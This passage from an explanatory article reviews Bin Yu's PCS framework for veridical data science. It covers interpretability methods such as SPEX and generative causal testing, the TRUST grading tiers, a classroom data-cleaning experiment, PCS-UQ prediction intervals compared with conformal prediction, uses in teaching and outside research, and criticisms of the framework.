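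Butler and colleagues used the same three kinds of text and added a set of captioned images. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, a linear method that scores each part separately. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls to the model, but overall it ran only about three times faster on film reviews and five times faster on images. When they simulated large interactions without the smaller ones inside them, the trees did badly. If the trees predict the language model poorly, the interactions found in them may reveal little about it.

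Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, treating each head as an input to switch on or off. On history questions, a Llama model kept more of its accuracy when they used ProxySPEX rather than LASSO to choose which heads to remove.

### Testing explanations with brain scans

Singh continued this line of work at Microsoft Research with Alexander Huth's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Richard Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) used language models to suggest what different parts of the brain respond to, then tested the suggestions in a scanner. Antonello and Singh contributed equally, and Yu and Huth supervised the work together.

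Three people had listened to about 20 hours of stories while a scanner recorded activity in thousands of voxels, cubes of brain tissue 2.6 millimetres across. For each voxel, the researchers trained a linear model to predict its response from a language model's internal representation of the words. They found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and asked GPT-4 to summarise what they had in common, such as "food preparation". GPT-4 then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's summary. The same three people read these stories inside the scanner.

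Of the 51 voxels tested, 17 in each person, 41 (80 per cent) responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others, compared with about half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The average effect was statistically significant in all three people. However, Antonello and colleagues had picked voxels with particularly stable predictions, so the success rate for a typical voxel is probably lower.

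They also tested larger regions. In one participant, the new stories raised activity in all eight regions with known functions, and many of the summaries matched earlier research, such as "body parts" for an area known to respond to bodies. The researchers then tried to distinguish three place-related regions with similar functions by writing text that would activate one but not the other two. This worked for two of the three, although the summary for one of them was "unappetizing foods" rather than a place. A search for new regions in the prefrontal cortex gave less consistent results, with 47 of 73 candidates responding as predicted in one person but only 21 of 128 in another.

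The researchers built two models of each voxel, each from a different language model. Voxels whose two models agreed more closely tended to respond better to the new stories. This link between stability and success supports the PCS argument for checking stability before trusting an interpretation. However, a successful test does not show that a summary is unique or complete. One voxel's summary was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think such a voxel more plausibly responds to social gatherings in general.

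### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that important decisions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice should use models that are interpretable from the start, not black boxes explained afterward. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and the person affected by a decision may not know where. A plausible but wrong explanation could also make people trust a model they should reject. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision.

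Tests of descriptive accuracy partly answer Rudin's objection, because they measure how wrong an explanation is. SPEX builds a separate explanation for each input, so a user can measure the error for that input. But the results also support Rudin. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX failed to explain about half of the variation in the model's output, which would be hard to defend in a courtroom or hospital.

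Yu's group agrees with Rudin more than its work on neural networks might suggest. Like the PDR paper, Singh recommends a simple model "whenever possible". Rudin's advice is sound for a table of patient records, where FIGS or another small model may predict just as well. It is harder to follow for open-ended language tasks, which no small, readable model can do. For those tasks, a tested explanation can help find a model's errors, but it is not enough reason to trust the model with a high-stakes decision.

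### Grading the methods

Sanchez and Yu propose a framework called TRUST for judging how much evidence supports an interpretation method. It has five tiers, and the later ones require stronger outside evidence:

1. Task-aligned PDR foundations: the model predicts well, and the explanation is accurate and useful for the task.
2. Rigorous epistemic grounding: independent experts or established knowledge support the explanations, with safeguards against wishful thinking.
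3. Unifying semantic understanding: the explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. Scope transferability: the method works across dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
5. Targeted prospective validation: people act on the explanations, for example by running an experiment, and the results confirm them.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods:

| Tier | Iterative random forests | CD-T | SPEX | Generative causal testing |
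|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. PDR foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Epistemic grounding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Semantic understanding | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Scope transferability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

They tested CD-T on a model that reads pathology reports and assigns a Gleason score, which helps to predict the course of prostate cancer. Urologists found that the words CD-T highlighted were relevant to the diagnosis. But a circuit of attention heads describes the flow of a computation, and there is no clear evidence that doctors can translate that into a medical reason. No one has used the results to improve a decision or make the model safer, so CD-T does not reach the fifth tier.

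Sanchez and Yu looked at SPEX's results on HotpotQA, where the interactions it found overlapped with the passages that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The annotators only listed these passages, so the comparison cannot show whether SPEX combined them correctly. The interactions are also hard to read, and no experts reviewed them interactively. Sanchez and Yu conclude that SPEX can help detect faulty reasoning but has not led to actions that correct it. This seems slightly harsh, since removing the sentence about stretching improved the Llama model's answers, though only in a single example.

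Generative causal testing gets its top grade because the method includes an experiment. Its weak point is descriptive accuracy, because GPT-4's summary of what the voxel model has learned may be oversimplified or invented.

Yu co-wrote the papers that introduced all four methods and the framework that grades them. Sanchez and Yu say that iterative random forests inspired TRUST's core principles, so that method's top score is unsurprising. The low grades for SPEX and CD-T show some willingness to criticise the group's own work, but the table includes no outside methods. Independent graders would need to apply the tiers to widely used methods such as SHAP and LIME before the grades could show much about how Yu's methods compare with others.

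## How far PCS has spread, and the objections to it

Researchers can cite PCS without using it, so a citation count is poor evidence of its reach. Examples of its use are better evidence. Applications by Yu's co-authors show that the framework is useful to the people who built it, but a course or study by someone with no tie to Yu is stronger evidence of spread, because that person had less reason to choose PCS over the alternatives.

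### Work by Yu and her co-authors

Most of the detailed applications come from Yu's own circle, and many are medical. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* (2022), which Yu co-wrote, examined decision rules for children with blunt injuries to the torso. The team varied the judgement calls in developing and validating a rule, but not those in cleaning the data. In *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024), Ahmed Alaa and Yu apply the PCS principles to large models that developers train on broad collections of data and that hospitals then adapt. Hospital data scientists often cannot see the developers' choices, which makes stability hard to check.

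A classroom experiment offers more direct evidence that data cleaning matters. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) describes a graduate course that Yu taught at Berkeley in spring 2025. The students all received the same instructions, the same advice from a paediatric emergency doctor, and the same records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries, with 125 variables. They had to clean the data and propose a rule for deciding which children need a CT scan, which can reveal a dangerous brain injury but exposes the child to radiation. Of the 57 students, 19 let the researchers use their cleaned datasets.

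The students handled missing and contradictory entries very differently. Some kept fewer than 20 per cent of the variables, and others dropped nearly a third of the patients. Rewolinski and Yu applied one published decision rule, unchanged, to all 19 datasets. The false negative rate, which reflects missed injuries, ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 per cent. They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and applied the rule to those. The rate varied more between students than between bootstrap samples of any one student's dataset, partly because a few datasets gave extreme results.

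In a second test, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 70 per cent of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The middle half of the false negative rates covered a wider range across the 19 students than across the bootstrap samples for 14 of those students. Four datasets needed more cleaning before the model would run, so the researchers had to make some judgement calls of their own.

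An interval based only on sampling error would therefore have missed a source of uncertainty about as large as the one it measured. In *Veridical Data Science Towards Trustworthy AI*, Yu (2025) reports a similar result from a 2021 class in which three groups of students each worked with a doctor. Still, the 2025 participants were volunteers working on a first project for a class, and experienced analysts might have disagreed less.

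Professional researchers also reach different conclusions from the same data. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 published social-science findings. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26 per cent found no effect or the opposite effect. The study supports Yu's diagnosis of the problem but does not test whether PCS fixes it.

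### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome for a new case, such as the sale price of a house, with a stated frequency. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, built on a method from Yu and Barter's textbook to produce such intervals. For a target of 90 per cent, it works as follows:

1. Fit several algorithms to part of the data and keep those that best predict the rest.
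2. Refit the surviving algorithms on 1,000 bootstrap samples. For each known case, collect predictions only from models whose samples left that case out.
3. Find the median of these predictions and their 5th and 95th percentiles. Stretch every interval around its median by the same factor, γ, until the intervals contain 90 per cent of the known outcomes.

If a new case has a median prediction m and lower and upper percentiles l and u, its interval runs from m − γ(m − l) to m + γ(u − m). Suppose γ is 1.5. If the predictions for an unusual house run from £280,000 to £330,000, with a median of £300,000, its interval is £270,000 to £345,000. An ordinary house with the same median, but predictions from £295,000 to £305,000, gets a narrower interval of £292,500 to £307,500.

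Agarwal and colleagues compared the method with conformal prediction, a family of techniques that can add intervals to any prediction model. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the analyst fits the model on half the data and measures its errors on the other half. If 90 per cent of those errors are smaller than q, the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q. Coverage, the frequency with which intervals contain the true value, is guaranteed to match the stated level on average if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although the intervals may then be too wide to be useful. It doesn't ensure 90 per cent coverage within each subgroup.

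The comparison used 17 datasets and included two refinements of conformal prediction. The Studentized version adjusts the width of each prediction interval to the expected size of the error, and jackknife+-after-bootstrap refits the model on many bootstrap samples.

| Method | Coverage across datasets (target 90%) | How much narrower PCS intervals were on average | Coverage within subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
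| PCS | 90.2–92.0% | – | Consistently met the target |
| Split conformal | 89.2–91.4% | 10–20% | Too low in several |
| Studentized conformal | 89.4–91.2% | 10–20% | Met the target |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | 89.8–91.9% | 5% | Too low in some |

All the methods came close to the target coverage overall, so the advantages of PCS were narrower intervals and more reliable coverage of subgroups. How much narrower the intervals are depends heavily on the method PCS is compared with. In her 2025 lecture, Yu said they were about 20 per cent narrower than those of the best conformal method, but that comparison did not include jackknife+-after-bootstrap.

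Agarwal and colleagues helped the conformal methods by using test results to choose the type of model for each, which nobody could do in practice. But two of the three methods had to use the same type of model on every dataset, while PCS could choose a different one each time. Some of PCS's gain may therefore come from choosing a model for each dataset, which an analyst could also do before applying conformal prediction.

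Agarwal and colleagues also proved that a modified version of their method has guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data. The modified version sets aside data for calibration. The version in the experiments uses the same data to screen models and calibrate the intervals, so the evidence for its coverage is experimental.

The experiments also left out much of what distinguishes PCS from older methods. They kept only the best algorithm for each dataset, and the datasets had no missing values, so the intervals did not reflect the choice between good models or between cleaning rules. The class experiment suggests that intervals for messy medical records might need to be considerably wider.

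Refitting is also slow for large neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories, the methods gave a list of possible labels for each image instead of a range. The full PCS method listed 3.7 labels on average and took 350 minutes, while the best conformal method listed 6.5 and took two minutes. A shortcut that trains one network and adds random noise to its settings listed 4.2 labels and took three minutes.

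### Teaching outside Berkeley

Yu and Barter (2024) turned PCS into a textbook, *Veridical Data Science*, published by MIT Press in October 2024 and also free online. According to Amstat News' *People News*, it grew out of a graduate class that Yu had taught at Berkeley for many years. In a note on the University of Waterloo's website, Yu writes that the book took nine years and calls Barter a former student. The book relies mainly on case studies and uses little mathematics, so that both students and specialists in other fields can read it. It also extends the reality check to every stage of an analysis, including searches for groups in data that have no outcome to predict.

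The best-documented use of PCS outside Berkeley is at Rutgers University. In a November 2025 column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Ruobin Gong describes updating a master's course on regression and time series with Matteo Bonvini, who taught the other section. Both set textbooks were more than 20 years old. In autumn 2024, they added *Veridical Data Science* as a third reading and as the guide to a written project that ended in a prediction contest. The book covers work that standard statistics courses often neglect, such as framing a question, cleaning data and explaining the limits of a result.

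Gong reports that students liked the open-ended project and that the contest, with local chocolates as an incentive, kept them improving their models. This account comes from an enthusiastic teacher and doesn't compare what students learned in the old and new versions of the course. Gong also says the material is hard to teach because data cleaning is messy and no neat mathematical theory describes its effects. Redesigning a course also takes committed instructors, and often teaching assistants and university support.

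Gong and Bonvini discussed their experience with Yu and Andrew Bray, also of Berkeley, at a statistics conference in August 2025. Joshua Rosenberg of the University of Tennessee moderated the panel. The *Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education* published the panel interview on 8 April 2026, according to CITRIS, a research centre to which Yu belongs. In *Veridical Data Science and the Data Science Life Cycle in Action*, Sanchez (2026) summarises the panel's argument for the framework, which is that traditional statistics does not fully address the uncertainty that analysts' choices introduce.

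The panel also discussed how language models complicate teaching a course based on the framework. Gong (2026), in *Data Science in the Classroom*, calls help from these models now indispensable. Yet the framework is meant to teach students to make and defend judgement calls, which a language model can make for them. In Rewolinski and Yu's workflow, analysts may use AI for starter code and documentation if they check the output, but only analysts and subject experts may draw conclusions from charts.

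Bray adapted the framework for an introductory undergraduate course, but that course is weaker evidence of spread than the one at Rutgers because it is at Berkeley. The Rutgers case shows that outside teachers can use part of the framework without rebuilding a whole course around it, but not how many have done so.

### Research outside Yu's group

The most substantial outside use of PCS is in reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own decisions, such as when a health app should send a reminder. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) adapts PCS, which Yu and Kumbier had designed mainly for predictions from a fixed dataset. It adds checks on whether an algorithm adjusts to each user and whether it can improve results under real-world constraints. It also extends computability to cover the practical limits of a study,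 and stability to cover performance in a range of plausible environments.

Yu's 2025 lecture lists reinforcement learning among the extensions of PCS "by others", which supports treating that extension as independent work. The extension is good evidence of influence because the researchers changed PCS where it did not fit their problem. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* also describes an extension to rule-based models, which added a principle of simplicity based on the rules' total length.

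In *VDSAgents*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built PCS into a team of AI agents that analyse data. Four agents handle successive stages, from defining the problem to evaluating the results, and a fifth applies the PCS principles throughout. The fifth agent creates several versions of the dataset, for instance by filling in missing values in different ways. The system then trains a model on each version and compares the models. The agents' instructions include statements from Yu and Barter's textbook. On nine datasets, the system outperformed two existing systems, AutoKaggle and DataInterpreter. But it also had tools for testing and repairing code, so this result does not show how much PCS contributed.

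*Deep learning enhanced the diagnostic merit of serum glycome for multiple cancers* (2023), a study of cancer diagnosis from sugar molecules in the blood, makes lighter use of PCS. The researchers state that they followed PCS throughout the statistical analysis. They tested their models on a separate group of patients and repeated the evaluation 40 times. These practices are sound, but many researchers who had never heard of PCS would have done much the same.

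Neither of these last two papers is clearly independent of Yu. *VDSAgents* lists addresses in China and Singapore, but that does not rule out a past connection with her.

Some papers mention PCS without really using it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) sets out its own procedure and explains how steps such as pilot studies and version control match the three principles. In *Statistical Workflow* (2025), Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath use "veridical data science" as a name for the problem of combining data, subject knowledge, mathematics and computation. They call fitting these practical steps into a general theory "an ongoing challenge". This is recognition from prominent statisticians, but they don't apply PCS or treat it as having solved the problem.

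### Who decides what is reasonable?

PCS seems to have attracted little published criticism, and some of the clearest statements of its limits come from its developers. Yu and Kumbier acknowledged from the start that the choice of perturbations is subjective, and asked analysts to justify it in writing. The torso-injury study went further by basing its alternatives on discussions between clinicians and data scientists.

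These steps help, but reasonable people can still disagree about what to exclude. In the class experiment, some doctors might reject a dataset that had lost nearly a third of its patients. Excluding the extreme datasets would have reduced the spread between students and made data cleaning seem less important.

Rewolinski and colleagues offer a method, DECIDE, for focusing such disputes on the decisions that matter most. It compares versions of an analysis that differ in only one decision. Suppose an analysis involves three decisions, including how to clean the data, with two options each, giving eight versions. The analyst assesses the cleaning decision by forming four pairs that agree on the other two decisions and measuring the difference in results within each pair. If the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is only 3, but the maximum shows that cleaning matters a great deal under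 one combination of the other decisions. The analyst still chooses which options to include and whether to report the average or the maximum.

Fixing the list of perturbations before seeing any results would be a firmer safeguard. Researchers have proposed such preregistration protocols for multiverse analysis, which reruns an analysis under many combinations of choices. Rewolinski and Yu prefer to allow open exploration and then demand strong evidence of stability, because preregistration can limit unexpected discoveries. That concern is fair in early research, but their approach lets an analyst report only the perturbations that a favoured result survives. Documentation makes this easier to detect only if the reader knows which perturbations are missing.

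### Stable but wrong

Stable results can still be wrong. If a hospital's scale added two kilograms to every patient's weight, bootstrap samples, different cleaning rules and different models would all give stable results with the same error. Yu addresses the general problem with the reality check, which works well for catching a model that consistently predicts badly. It would not catch the faulty scale if the held-out weights came from the same scale, because a model could predict those readings very accurately.

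The pneumonia model poses a harder problem, because the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death was a real pattern that helped it predict. Neither more bootstrap samples nor a random held-out set would have shown that it was misleading. Subject knowledge did, which PCS also counts as a reality check, but this check depends on someone noticing the problem.

In her 2025 lecture, Yu describes PCS as a prerequisite for causal conclusions and separately recommends outside validation of those conclusions. The cell experiments in the heart study are an example of such validation. Passing a PCS check therefore makes a result a better candidate for outside validation but cannot replace it.

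### Similar ideas elsewhere

Other statisticians developed related methods separately. In 2010, Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published stability selection, which runs a variable-selection method on many random halves of a dataset and keeps the variables selected most often. Under certain assumptions, it limits the expected number of variables selected wrongly. The stability score in iterative random forests uses a similar idea but has no such guarantee.

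Multiverse analysis is closer to the broader aims of PCS. Rewolinski, Yu and colleagues state that it arose independently of PCS, as did two related methods. Specification curve analysis displays the results of many reasonable versions of a model, and vibration of effects measures how far an estimate moves when the analyst adjusts for different variables. A paper that reruns its analysis in several ways is therefore evidence of Yu's influence only if it draws on PCS.

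Yu defends PCS as a combination and extension of existing ideas. Rewolinski and Yu even call it "common sense" in hindsight. In practice, PCS differs most clearly from a multiverse analysis in its prediction screen, which first removes models that predict badly. A multiverse analysis can give those models the same weight as ones that predict well.

Like these methods, PCS can also produce an impractical number of versions of an analysis. Ten decisions with three options each produce 59,049. Rewolinski and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that a small set of well-justified models is often more informative than a huge multiverse. The computability principle already requires analysts to limit the number of versions, but it provides no way to choose which ones to keep.
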